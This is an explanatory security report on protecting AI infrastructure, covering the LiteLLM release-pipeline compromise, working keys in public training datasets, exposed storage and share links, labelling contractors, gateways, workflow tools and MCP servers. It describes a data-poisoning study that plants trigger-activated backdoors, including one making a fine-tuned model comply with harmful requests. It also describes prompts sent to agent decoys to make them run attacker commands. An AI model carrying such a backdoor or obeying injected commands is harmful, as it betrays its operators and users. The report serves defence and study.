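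Eleven days later the attacker targeted the release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes each new version of LiteLLM. Python users install LiteLLM from PyPI, a public site for Python packages. The attacker tried to make the pipeline fetch its code from a lookalike repository but could not get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to turn off the restriction.

A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier the same week to publish bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

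| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the restrictions and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Container images of the same version follow |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's team learns of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the version |
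| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |

The release appeared at about 4:40 a.m. US Pacific time. The container images remained available an hour longer than the PyPI package because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

Version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM stole credentials and could load further code from the attacker. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), traces the theft to a startup hook, which is code that Python runs whenever it starts. The malware could therefore run on an infected machine even when the engineer was using a program unrelated to LiteLLM.

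Wiz, the security company that reported the 2024 flaw in Ollama, found that users had downloaded the package about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims is probably lower, because build systems often download the same package repeatedly and some copies may never have run. Still, there is good evidence that the theft worked. Within about four and a half hours of the release, someone was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use, which Wiz recognised as the usual preparation for LLMjacking. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, but a company can easily miss a stolen key until it receives the bill, and may then choose not to disclose the theft.

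The security controls were not very independent of each other, although LiteLLM wrote in its initial report on the day of the attack that the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls". Wang concedes that the owner's token would also have let the attacker loosen or remove the two-engineer rule, and suggests that the attacker used separate identities only to attract less attention. The relaxed approval rule therefore made the attack less noticeable but probably didn't decide the outcome, and the unrevoked key and the unlimited token mattered much more.

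### The separate compromise in March

Attackers had also used a different method to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI in March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* traces that incident to the company's build system, which ran Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had tampered with. Investigators later linked the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members. Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

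SOCRadar, a security company, traces the March attack to a credential that its owner had rotated but not fully revoked. The victims had little time to react. According to Assured Intelligence (2026), Wiz saw the thieves test stolen secrets and then use them to explore the victims' cloud accounts, in some cases within 24 hours of the theft.

### Working keys in public training data

A key can also end up in a dataset that its owner has never heard of. People build training datasets by collecting large amounts of code, web pages and conversations, along with any secrets they contain. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding secrets, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the search covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

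Truffle has a commercial interest in large numbers, but this count is more reliable than most counts of leaked passwords because Truffle checked whether each credential was still valid. A scanner that only looks for suspicious text also reports expired keys, examples from manuals and strings that merely resemble keys. To check what the keys gave access to, Truffle looked only at information such as the size of a database and did not read the contents.

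| Type of credential | Number that worked | What they opened |
|---|---|---|
| Database logins | 8,594 | 3.5 terabytes of data |
| Google Cloud keys for programs | 8,557 | 3,811 cloud projects |
| Keys for Mailgun (email) and Slack (workplace chat) | 5,885 | The ability to send messages in the owner's name |
| Amazon cloud keys | 3,343 | 907 could list the account's storage folders |
| GitHub tokens | 349 | 223 could change code in repositories |
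| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | The ability to upload container images |

Most of these leaks would probably do their owners little damage, even when the keys work. Many of the databases had names such as "test" or "myfirstdatabase" and seemed to come from tutorials and side projects. The median database on MongoDB, a popular database program, was 2.8 megabytes, about the size of one photograph. Only about a quarter of the Amazon keys could list storage folders.

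The exceptions are serious, however. Eighty-nine of the MongoDB databases held more than a gigabyte, and the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. The Amazon keys gave access to at least 51.7 terabytes of storage whose owners had blocked public access. Truffle also reports one secret that exposed personal data on an estimated 3.7 per cent of the world's population, or about 300 million people. It left the details for a later article, so the estimate is hard to assess.

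There are only 349 GitHub tokens, but the LiteLLM attack shows what someone can do with just one. Of the 349, 112 could administer an organisation and 130 could rewrite the automated workflows that build and release software. Ayrey notes that none of the PyPI tokens in the data still worked, but the GitHub tokens could still put PyPI packages at risk. LiteLLM's attacker published on PyPI by taking over the company's GitHub account.

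One Amazon key belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Somebody had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, probably to get help with the code. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Other people copied all or part of the collection, so the key appeared about 18 times. The person who pasted the key had not uploaded anything to a public site, and a search of the company's own repositories would not have found the leak.

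Removing such a key from the data is slow, because someone has to persuade the publisher of each copy to do it. The publishers can't revoke the key, since they don't control the account. Only the lending company or Amazon could do that, and the company first had to learn that the key had leaked.

### Leaks at leading AI companies

Well-funded AI companies leak secrets too. In November 2025 Wiz surveyed the companies on the AI 50, *Forbes* magazine's list of promising private AI businesses, and found that 65 per cent had leaked secrets on GitHub that it could confirm were real. Besides the current files in the companies' main repositories, Wiz also searched places an ordinary scan might miss, such as deleted forks and old commits. Almost half of its warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply.

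The percentage counts a company that leaked one minor key the same as a company that leaked many important ones, so it measures how common the mistake is rather than how much damage it could do. Wiz, like Truffle, sells products that address the problem. The lack of replies is perhaps the more worrying result, because a company that doesn't read such warnings won't revoke the key.

### Short-lived credentials

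The best protection is to have no permanent key to leak. Many cloud companies can issue a program a temporary credential each time it needs one, after checking which machine or service made the request. If the furniture shop's training machines used these credentials to fetch the chats, the engineer would have no storage key to paste into a notebook, and a credential printed in an error message would stop working within hours. The attacker could not have used LiteLLM's master key in October if it had expired in May.

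Short-lived credentials help less when an intruder controls the machine that receives them, since the intruder can take each new one as it arrives. After the March compromise, LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* announced a move to temporary credentials for publishing on PyPI. Temporary credentials protect against someone who steals a publishing password. In October the attacker didn't need a password, because LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version.

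The same limit applies to LiteLLM's switch on 15 November to signing its container images without a stored key. Attackers can no longer steal the signing key, but if they hijacked the pipeline, they could presumably still sign any image they built with it.

When a service offers only permanent keys, the engineer can at least give each program its own key, with the fewest permissions and the lowest spending limit that will work. The engineer can also store the keys in a secrets manager, a service that supplies them to approved programs when they run, so that the code contains only the name of the secret. Malware like that in version 1.107.0 could still read a key on a running machine, but the thief could do less with each stolen key.

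### Scanning before a commit

A secret scanner can check files on the engineer's machine and block a commit that seems to contain a key. The mistake is easiest to fix at this point, because the key hasn't left the machine and nobody has to revoke it. A second check on the hosting site can block an upload, which helps when an engineer has skipped or never installed the first one.

Scanners work best on keys with a distinctive format. They can miss a password that an engineer made up. Scanners set to report anything that looks random raise many false alarms, as Bandit probably did with passwords in model repositories. Testing whether a suspected key works, as Truffle did, removes most false alarms but requires sending the key to the service that issued it.

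The scanner should read notebook outputs as well as code. The team should also scan the full history of its existing projects, because a check on new commits won't find a key committed two years ago. Neither check covers a key that someone pastes into a chatbot or that a program writes to a log.

A scanner might have stopped LiteLLM's commit in May. Once the file was public, better detection would have changed little, because the team had already noticed the leak but had no way to make sure that somebody finished dealing with it.

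### Revoking a leaked key

When a key becomes public, the owner should revoke it immediately, even if this interrupts a service. Creating the replacement first is reasonable for a routine change, but with a leaked key it gives thieves more time to use it. The interruption is shorter if the team keeps a list of which programs use each key and has practised replacing one.

The owner should then try the old key and confirm that the service rejects it. This check takes a minute and would have exposed LiteLLM's oversight in May. A note in a task list that someone has "dealt with" the key is not enough, because it could mean that they removed the file, created a new key or revoked the old one.

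The next step is to check how the key was used between the leak and its revocation. An intruder may have used it to obtain other credentials, which keep working after the original stops. If LiteLLM had revoked the master key on 11 October, the attacker would still have had the owner's GitHub token and the tokens of two engineers. For the same reason, LiteLLM told everyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on an internet-connected machine to replace every password and key that the machine could reach. The company also revoked every token for its internal systems and outside suppliers, including those it had no evidence were stolen.

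The company that issued a key can also revoke it without waiting for the owner, and Truffle is asking more service providers to work with it on this. Automatic revocation could shut down a customer's service without warning, so a provider may prefer to email the customer and wait. Waiting is reasonable for a key in a private repository, where few people can see it, but much harder to defend for a working key in a public dataset, because anyone can download the dataset and the key's owner may never read the email.

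## Training data stored or shared without access control

Closing the furniture shop's folder of chats doesn't get back any copies strangers have already made. The shop can't revoke the customers' home addresses in those copies the way it could revoke a leaked key.

Outsiders may be able to read the chats in such a folder, which exposes the customers. They may also be able to change the chats, so that the chatbot learns from text an attacker wrote. The folder may also contain data the shop should never have collected or kept, such as card numbers some customers typed by mistake. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. Making the folder read-only prevents changes but not copying, and adding a password leaves the card numbers in place for anyone who steals the password.

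### Buckets, links, databases and documents

Cloud companies call a storage folder a bucket or a container. Its owner can make it public, and then anyone who knows the address can download the files without logging in. Researchers often do this because it is an easy way to publish a dataset. Data leaks when someone makes the wrong bucket public or later adds private files to a public one. TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online* describes a public bucket of 346,381 files belonging to WotNot, a chatbot company. The files included passports and medical records, and WotNot took more than two months to close the bucket after researchers first warned it.

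A signed link gives access to files in a private bucket. The owner chooses which files the link covers, what its holder may do with them, and when it expires. Software uses the account's secret key to calculate a code, called a signature, from these terms and puts both in a web address. If someone changes the terms without the key, the link stops working because the signature no longer matches. But the storage service doesn't check who is using the link. Anyone who obtains it gets the same access, so it is a secret like an API key, even though it looks like an ordinary web address.

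A database is open if it accepts requests from the internet without a login, as many Ollama servers do. Requiring a login adds little protection if anyone can pass it. Chat & Ask AI, an app that forwards questions to several companies' models, kept its users' chats on Firebase, Google's app platform. The app checked that each visitor had an account but not which chats that account should be able to see. According to the news site 404 Media, Firebase's defaults make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and the app's configuration let such users into its storage. An independent researcher found 300 million messages there from more than 25 million users.

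Office documents often have a setting that gives access to anyone with the link. The link then works as a password shared by everyone who has received it, and people forward links far more casually than passwords. Software can also make links public. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026) reports that researchers found links to material shared from Meta's AI assistant Muse in public records of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. Those records contain website names but not the addresses of individual pages, so the hard-to-guess part of each link was presumably in the website name. Meta paused the sharing feature.

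### How one link opened 38 terabytes at Microsoft

Microsoft's AI researchers published open-source training data and image-recognition models through a signed link in a public GitHub repository. In June 2023, Wiz discovered that the link also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, these included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 people.

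Anyone who creates such a link on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has to choose three settings. In this case, each choice caused a different part of the problem.

| Setting | Choice | Result | What would have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole storage account | Strangers could reach the backups | The folder of published files |
| Permission | Full control | Strangers could delete or replace files | Reading only |
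| Expiry | October 2021, later changed to October 2051 | The link still worked in June 2023 | A date at which someone reviews the link |

The private files leaked solely because of the link's scope. If the link had covered only the published folder, the backups would have stayed private regardless of the other two settings.

The permission also put people outside Microsoft at risk. The published models were in a format that uses pickle, so an attacker could have replaced one with a malicious file, and anyone who then followed Microsoft's instructions would have run the attacker's program. A narrower scope would not have prevented this, because the link was supposed to cover the models.

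The link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. A day after that date, someone extended it by 30 years, probably because the downloads had stopped working. Without the extension, the exposure would have ended after about 14 months, more than 20 months before Wiz found it. Microsoft disabled the link two days after Wiz's report, when it had been public for almost three years. Neither company says when the backups were added to the account, so the private files may have been exposed for less time.

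Administrators had little chance of noticing the exposure. The researchers used an account-level link, which a user's browser creates and signs without Azure recording it. The account still appeared private, and Azure had no list of links for an administrator to check. To cancel such a link, the owner has to replace the account key, which also disables every other link signed with that key.

Microsoft (2023) replied that the files belonged to two former employees, that no customer data had leaked, and that Azure's link feature had no vulnerability. That fairly describes a misconfiguration, although Azure set no upper limit on how long an account-level link could last. Microsoft also disclosed that its own scanner had flagged this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. LiteLLM's master key was also detected without anyone acting on the finding. Microsoft's reply does not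 mention the write access or the risk to people who downloaded the models.

Neither company reports that anyone else misused the link. An owner needs access logs to detect such misuse, and Wiz points out that Azure customers have to turn these on for each storage account and pay extra for them.

Microsoft now recommends that signed links cover as little as possible and last an hour or less. This works for a program that can request a new link each time, but not for a download link in public instructions that people may follow years later. For public links, Wiz's suggestion of keeping published files in a separate storage account is better. Even a link to the whole account would then expose nothing private, though it would still need to be read-only. Trend Micro investigated other overly permissive Microsoft links that allowed reading, writing and deletion, so the mistake was not limited to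 one research team.

### What later leaks contained

In the cases since 2025, outsiders found users' conversations more often than finished training sets.

| Company | What was open | Could outsiders change it? | Length of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | User data: chats and API keys in logs | Yes | Unknown |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Training data and instructions to contractors | Some of it | Unknown |
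| 302.ai, October 2026 | User data: chats, uploads and generated media | Unknown | Unknown |

Wiz examined DeepSeek's security just after the Chinese AI company's models attracted worldwide attention. Fortune (2025) reports that Wiz found an open database "within minutes". It required no password and gave visitors full control. According to Wiz, it held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in readable form. The oldest entries dated from 6 January 2025, about three weeks before Wiz published its findings, but this doesn't show when the database became reachable. DeepSeek closed it promptly. Wiz avoided intrusive queries and reported no misuse by others.

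The company 302.ai sells access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in a public Azure bucket. Images, video and audio made up almost all of the 22.72 terabytes, but the bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs, some of which contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, also lists business documents among the files.

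Some of the people affected had probably never heard of 302.ai. The logs included conversations with a sex-doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, and those customers presumably thought they were writing to the manufacturer. The furniture shop's customers would be in a similar position if the shop hired an outside gateway company that stored their chats.

Cybernews thought the 302.ai exposure was probably accidental but couldn't establish how it happened. It found no evidence that criminals had downloaded the files, and 302.ai took them offline when told. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't see who has accessed a public bucket.

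An experiment by the security company Dragos gives better evidence that strangers use what people tell AI services (summarised in BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*). Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent popular AI services about two million prompts containing unique web links and decoy credentials that alerted Dragos when anyone used them. Third parties opened the links and tried the Amazon credentials. An automatic program might open a link for harmless reasons, but harmless use of a cloud credential is less likely. Dragos attributes the results to several causes, including break-ins at providers and companies reading prompts without permission. The experiment therefore can't show how often open storage was the cause, or that anyone took data from DeepSeek or 302.ai.

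The chats at DeepSeek and 302.ai were user data, and nothing in the reports shows that either company trained a model on the exposed files. But such chats often become training data later, as they do at the furniture shop. If a company waits until then to protect them, they are unprotected while they still contain every name and address.

### Data sent to labelling contractors

Before training, people often have to label the data, for example by marking which of two answers is better. Many AI companies pay other companies to organise this work, and those companies divide it among many contractors. Each step creates another copy of the data or lets another group of people read it.

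Scale AI, a data-labelling company, kept instructions, training data and project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider opened 85 of these documents, containing thousands of pages. At least seven were confidential manuals for work on Google's models. Contractors described the system as "incredibly janky".

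Sharing training data through a single link lets a manager add a hundred contractors to a project without creating an account for each of them. But the manager can't later remove just one contractor, because everyone uses the same link.

Anyone who opened the documents could also edit some of them. If those included instructions for contractors, an outsider could have influenced the training data without editing the dataset directly. Changing one sentence about which answers count as good would alter the work of every contractor who followed it. TechRepublic reports no such tampering.

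*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some with sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. Its evidence included internal documents and real prompts that had reached the news site 404 Media. The journalists had good reason to look at this material, but it could have gone to someone else. Restricting it to named accounts would have kept strangers out, but that can't stop a contractor from passing on what they are allowed to read.

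The furniture shop's best protection is to send contractors less data. A contractor doesn't need the customer's surname or address to judge whether a reply was helpful. The shop can remove these before sharing the data and give each contractor only the batch they are working on.

### Why a small change to the data can matter

Someone who can write to a dataset can poison it by adding examples that teach the model something its developers don't want. One kind of poisoning creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain word or phrase, called a trigger. Testers are likely to miss it in ordinary tests because they don't know the trigger.

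Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model received roughly 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models trained on proportionally more text.

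The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each began with normal text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it reached the trigger, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured how much harder the text became to predict after the trigger, and counted an increase above 50 on their scale as a successful attack.

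With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for every size of model, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest model's training text was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016 per cent

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is what the furniture shop is doing. They fine-tuned a model from Meta with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The model still behaved normally without the trigger.

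An attacker who can write to a bucket could add far more than 250 files, but the low number matters because a small change is easy to overlook. If an attacker alters 250 of the shop's 50,000 chats, an employee who reads 100 chats at random has only about a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one altered chat, and may not recognise it.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors, and more complicated behaviour might need more examples. They used models no larger than 13 billion weights and didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. In one experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

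The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into their own training data, so they didn't demonstrate a complete attack. Getting poisoned web text collected is an additional obstacle, but an open bucket mostly removes it because the attacker can put files where the company will look for them. The attack still works only if the company trains on those files without noticing the change. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as another possible route, but say that researchers have studied its feasibility less.

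None of the leaks above is known to have led to poisoning. In Microsoft's case, an attacker would have had little reason to poison training data, since a malicious pickle put in place of a model would have run the attacker's code as soon as someone loaded it.

### The 2025 guidance on AI data security

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* (2025), joint advice written with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), it is intended mainly for defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The furniture shop's one engineer can still apply the basic measures, though not some of the others, such as using certified storage devices.

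The guidance recommends data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only what the task requires. The shop's website could delete anything that looks like a card number before saving a chat. The engineer could also replace real names and addresses with invented ones, so that the chatbot still learns what an order enquiry looks like. This masking should happen before training, because deleting a file later doesn't delete what a model has learned from it, and the agencies warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct sensitive training data from a model's answers. Automatic masking will miss some details, so the chats need other protection as well.

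Minimisation would have reduced the harm in nearly every case above, including those whose cause is still unclear. It also applies to the working passwords that Truffle Security found in public datasets. Engineers find it less attractive, though, because nobody knows in advance which data will be useful, and storage is cheap enough that keeping everything seems harmless.

The agencies recommend classifying the remaining data by sensitivity and restricting access accordingly. They add that new data from users needs the same protection as training data, which would cover chat logs like DeepSeek's if the company planned to train on them. At the shop, the training machines need to read the folder of cleaned chats, but only the program that cleans the chats needs to write to it.

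The guidance recommends that organisations record the path data takes through an AI system. This record shows which models used a bad dataset, but not necessarily who downloaded the data. For that, the shop also needs access logs from its storage service. If the logs were already on when the shop discovers a public folder, it may be able to tell customers whether anyone took their chats, but logs switched on afterwards won't show earlier downloads.

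Checksums help detect unauthorised changes. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The engineer calculates a checksum for each file after checking the data, then recalculates them just before training and compares the results. The original codes need to be stored where an intruder in the bucket can't reach them, or the intruder can replace them along with the files. A digital signature on the list of codes also guards against this. Neither method can detect poisoned data that was already there when the engineer first calculated the codes.

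The agencies also recommend checksums for datasets that consist of links to images or pages elsewhere on the web. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy it and put different content at the old address. The agencies estimate that an attacker could gain enough control of some datasets this way for about $1,000, and of one for as little as $60. The purchase effectively gives the attacker write access, even if the company that published the list has fully secured its own storage. Anyone who downloads the dataset can discard files that no longer match the published checksums.

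Provenance is a record of where data came from and who has changed it. The agencies propose a signed log that people can add to but not delete from, in which each person signs the changes they make. If one contractor's examples turn out to be poisoned, the company can use the log to find and remove that contractor's other examples. The log is more useful than a checksum when the person changing the data has permission to do so.

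Later experiments cast doubt on the guidance's suggestion to add enough clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, so that the model forgets them. Souly and colleagues found that 20 times as much clean text made almost no difference to their backdoors. The agencies gave this advice for inaccurate information, where it may still help, because true statements in the added data can contradict false ones. A backdoor's trigger seldom or never appears in clean text, so that text doesn't contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. Against a backdoor, the shop would do better to keep strangers from writing to the folder and to compare the checksums before training.

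## Gateways, notebooks and cloud accounts with too much access

An intruder who takes over one of the shop's programs can do whatever that program's account allows, so keeping strangers from writing to the folder of chats requires restricting the shop's own programs too. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. It doesn't prevent a break-in, but it limits what an intruder can do.

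### One account or five

Cloud companies let customers create separate accounts, often called roles, for programs. Each role has a list of permitted actions, such as reading one folder or renting a machine, and the cloud service refuses any other request.

The easiest role to set up is one that can do everything, because no request ever fails. Suppose the furniture shop's engineer creates such a role and uses it for the website, the notebook, the training job, the model server and the gateway. The model server doesn't need to read old chats or rent machines, but the role lets it do both. An intruder who breaks into any of the five can read every chat, replace the chatbot's weights, delete the backups and rent a hundred more machines at the shop's expense.

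With five separate roles, the damage depends on where the intruder gets in.

| Program | What its role permits | What an intruder there can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Add new chats to storage, send questions to the gateway | Read earlier chats |
| Notebook | Read the original chats, save cleaned ones | Replace the weights or rent machines |
| Training job | Read the cleaned chats, save new weights | Read the original chats |
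| Model server | Read the finished weights | Read stored chats or replace the weights |
| Gateway | Read its own database and the provider's key | Open the shop's storage |

The notebook is still the worst place for a break-in, because cleaning the chats requires reading them with every name and address still in them. The engineer can reduce the loss by giving the notebook access to only one month's chats at a time. An intruder in the model server can't open the stored chats but can read each new question as it arrives. The notebook's role doesn't allow an intruder to change the weights directly, but the intruder can still influence them by adding poisoned examples to the cleaned chats that the training job later reads.

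### The keys in a gateway

A gateway is harder to restrict because it needs many keys to work. Brandefense, a security company, points out that a gateway is a single point of failure because it collects credentials that used to be spread across separate applications.

There is a good argument for accepting this, because a gateway lets a company check identities and limit usage in one place, as Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* explains. An AI agent that an attacker has taken over can't switch these limits off, because they aren't part of the agent's code. At the furniture shop, an intruder on the website gets a virtual key with a small budget instead of the key to the commercial model, so a break-in there is less serious. But a break-in at the gateway becomes more serious, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if the gateway is much harder to break into than the website, and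 LiteLLM's flaws in 2026 make that doubtful.

The flaw that required the least from an attacker was CVE-2026-42208, which OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) scores at 9.3. The attacker didn't need a valid API key, because the error was in the code that checked keys. LiteLLM checks the key in each request by querying its database. A safe program sends the key separately from the query, so the database treats it only as a value to look up. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), one of LiteLLM's queries included the key in its own text. A caller could therefore send instructions in place of a key, and the database would carry them out, which is called SQL injection.

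An attacker could read the database and perhaps change it, but wouldn't necessarily get every key the gateway used. LiteLLM says the effect depended on the permissions of the gateway's database account and on what the database held. If the furniture shop kept the commercial provider's key in a configuration file, for example, an attacker might have found only the virtual keys. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7 before publishing its advisory, and advised operators whose gateways had been reachable from untrusted networks to check their database's query history.

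A gateway is also easy to take over if its operator never changed the default master key. In LiteLLM versions before 1.82.0, an attacker with that key could take control of the container with a single request, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. LiteLLM lets administrators write their own checks on requests in Python, and those versions ran this code without isolation as soon as an administrator registered it.

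### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

Microsoft (2026) described in August how intruders had taken over a LiteLLM gateway and two other AI systems. Microsoft thinks the gateway's intruder probably combined two flaws. The first was in a function that tests connections to outside tools by starting whatever program is named in the settings. The function required a login, but the second flaw, in the web library Starlette that LiteLLM uses, could let a caller bypass the login.

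The intruder's code first read the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These included provider keys, the master key and the address and password of the gateway's database. The code then used the password to copy the records of models and virtual keys. The intruder also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency, removed other people's miners and added a login key for later access.

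Microsoft recommends protecting gateways as "Tier-0" systems, those whose loss would endanger everything else. Its advice includes limiting the gateway's database account to the records it needs and keeping the database off the public internet. Both measures are sensible, but neither would have done much here because the intruder connected from the gateway itself and took records that the gateway needs.

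Moving the keys out of the environment variables has a similar limit. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers on decoy LiteLLM gateways who read the master key from the running program's memory rather than searching for files. Wherever the company stores a key, the gateway has to hold it in readable form to use it.

Restricting outgoing connections is probably more useful, because a gateway needs to contact only a few addresses. In Microsoft's case, the malware and the stolen keys both passed between the gateway and unfamiliar servers. A firewall that allowed connections only to the model providers and the database would have blocked direct traffic to those servers, although an intruder can still hide small amounts of data in DNS lookups. A company can also run two gateways, so that the one behind its public chatbot doesn't hold the keys its staff use.

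The second system was RAGFlow, a program that finds passages in a company's documents for a model to use in its answers. Microsoft couldn't determine which flaw the intruder used. The intruder changed the code that saves provider keys so that whenever an administrator entered a new key, RAGFlow also sent the intruder a copy. A company therefore needs to rebuild the infected program before entering replacement keys, or the intruder will get those too.

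### Workflow tools

Microsoft's remaining case involved Kestra, a workflow tool. Workflow tools automate a series of steps, such as copying each new order from a website into the accounts and emailing the customer. They need a credential for every service they connect, and many can run code. Microsoft thinks the intruder used CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that let outsiders bypass Kestra's login, and then created a workflow that ran commands. Kestra would have processed this as an ordinary job, like those the ShadowRay attackers sent to Ray.

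The worst consequence came from the operator giving Kestra's container access to the Docker socket, the connection through which programs control Docker. An operator may do this so that a workflow can start other containers, but anyone who can use the socket can also inspect every container on the machine. The intruder used it to read the containers' environment variables, where companies often put database passwords and cloud keys. Without that access, the intruder could still have mined cryptocurrency and stolen Kestra's own credentials, but would have needed another way into the neighbouring containers.

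Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, received 18 CVE entries between 2024 and 2026, though the total partly reflects how many researchers were looking for flaws. The four in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws are a better sign of danger, because CISA requires evidence of an attack before listing a flaw. Wiz lists Langflow among the many AI tools that ship without a login. On Wiz's Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a miner in a folder whose name resembled that of a folder created by the coding assistant Claude Code, so an administrator would be less likely to question it.

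The furniture shop might use n8n, the most common product in Censys' count of exposed AI software, to link its email, order system and accounts. An intruder who controlled the n8n server could then use its credentials for all three. Encrypting the stored credentials would protect them if someone stole a copy of the database, but not if an intruder controlled the server, because n8n has to decrypt a credential to use it. The shop can limit the damage by giving n8n an order-system account that can read new orders but not change prices or issue refunds.

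An attacker doesn't always need a flaw in the tool. Wiz saw people send prompts to decoys running several agent and workflow programs, apparently telling the agent to run a command that would contact the attacker's server. Wiz didn't capture the prompts, so it reconstructed their wording from the commands that ran. If the agent had a tool for running commands and ran this one, the attacker knew the method worked and could then use it to install a miner. A support chatbot that can only look up orders can't run the command, however persuasive the prompt is.

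### Tool servers that ask for no credentials

A server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) acts on its caller's behalf with the server's own credentials. If the furniture shop sets one up so that the chatbot can search the order database, the server logs in to the database without exposing the password to the chatbot. But the database can't identify who made the original request, so unless the MCP server checks the caller's identity, every caller has the same access as the chatbot. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

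OffSeq, a website that collects threat reports, summarises an experiment with a decoy MCP server that required no credentials. About 1,000 sources reached it between May and July 2026. Of these, 596 used the protocol correctly, and 24 went on to exploit the server. The 24 made 628 attempts to run commands, 255 to read files and 248 to look up secrets. Three credentials they took from the decoy were later used on a live Amazon account, in two cases to run language models.

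Only about 2 per cent of the visitors did anything harmful, and many of the rest were probably scanners. One persistent person or program could account for much of the reported rise in uses of the server's tools, from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, so the rise doesn't show that there were 22 times as many attackers. Wiz advises treating any AI service on the internet without a login as already compromised. Decoys can't prove that all such services are, but it is a safe assumption for an operator deciding whether to replace the server's keys.

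A gateway can also expose tool servers by mistake. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM versions before 1.84.0, with a severity score of 8.8. When LiteLLM failed to validate a key for an MCP request, it could fall back on another login method and create an empty user record instead of refusing the request. The record contained no restrictions, so LiteLLM let the caller through. A safer program denies access when a user record lists no permissions.

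Wiz, which discovered the flaw, reports that attackers exploited it on the company's decoys. Its example isn't very convincing, because the request was for the list of models, which someone guessing at weak keys might also request. Expert Insights says the flaw gave access to the MCP servers but not to the administrator's functions. This separation kept a serious flaw from allowing a complete takeover, at least where the tools themselves had limited access.

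### Notebooks

Restricting what a notebook can run would defeat its purpose, so the useful limits are on who can open it and what its machine can reach. Wiz lists Marimo, a notebook program, among the tools that ship without a login. A notebook with no login gives a stranger the same power as exploiting the flaws in LiteLLM and Kestra would.

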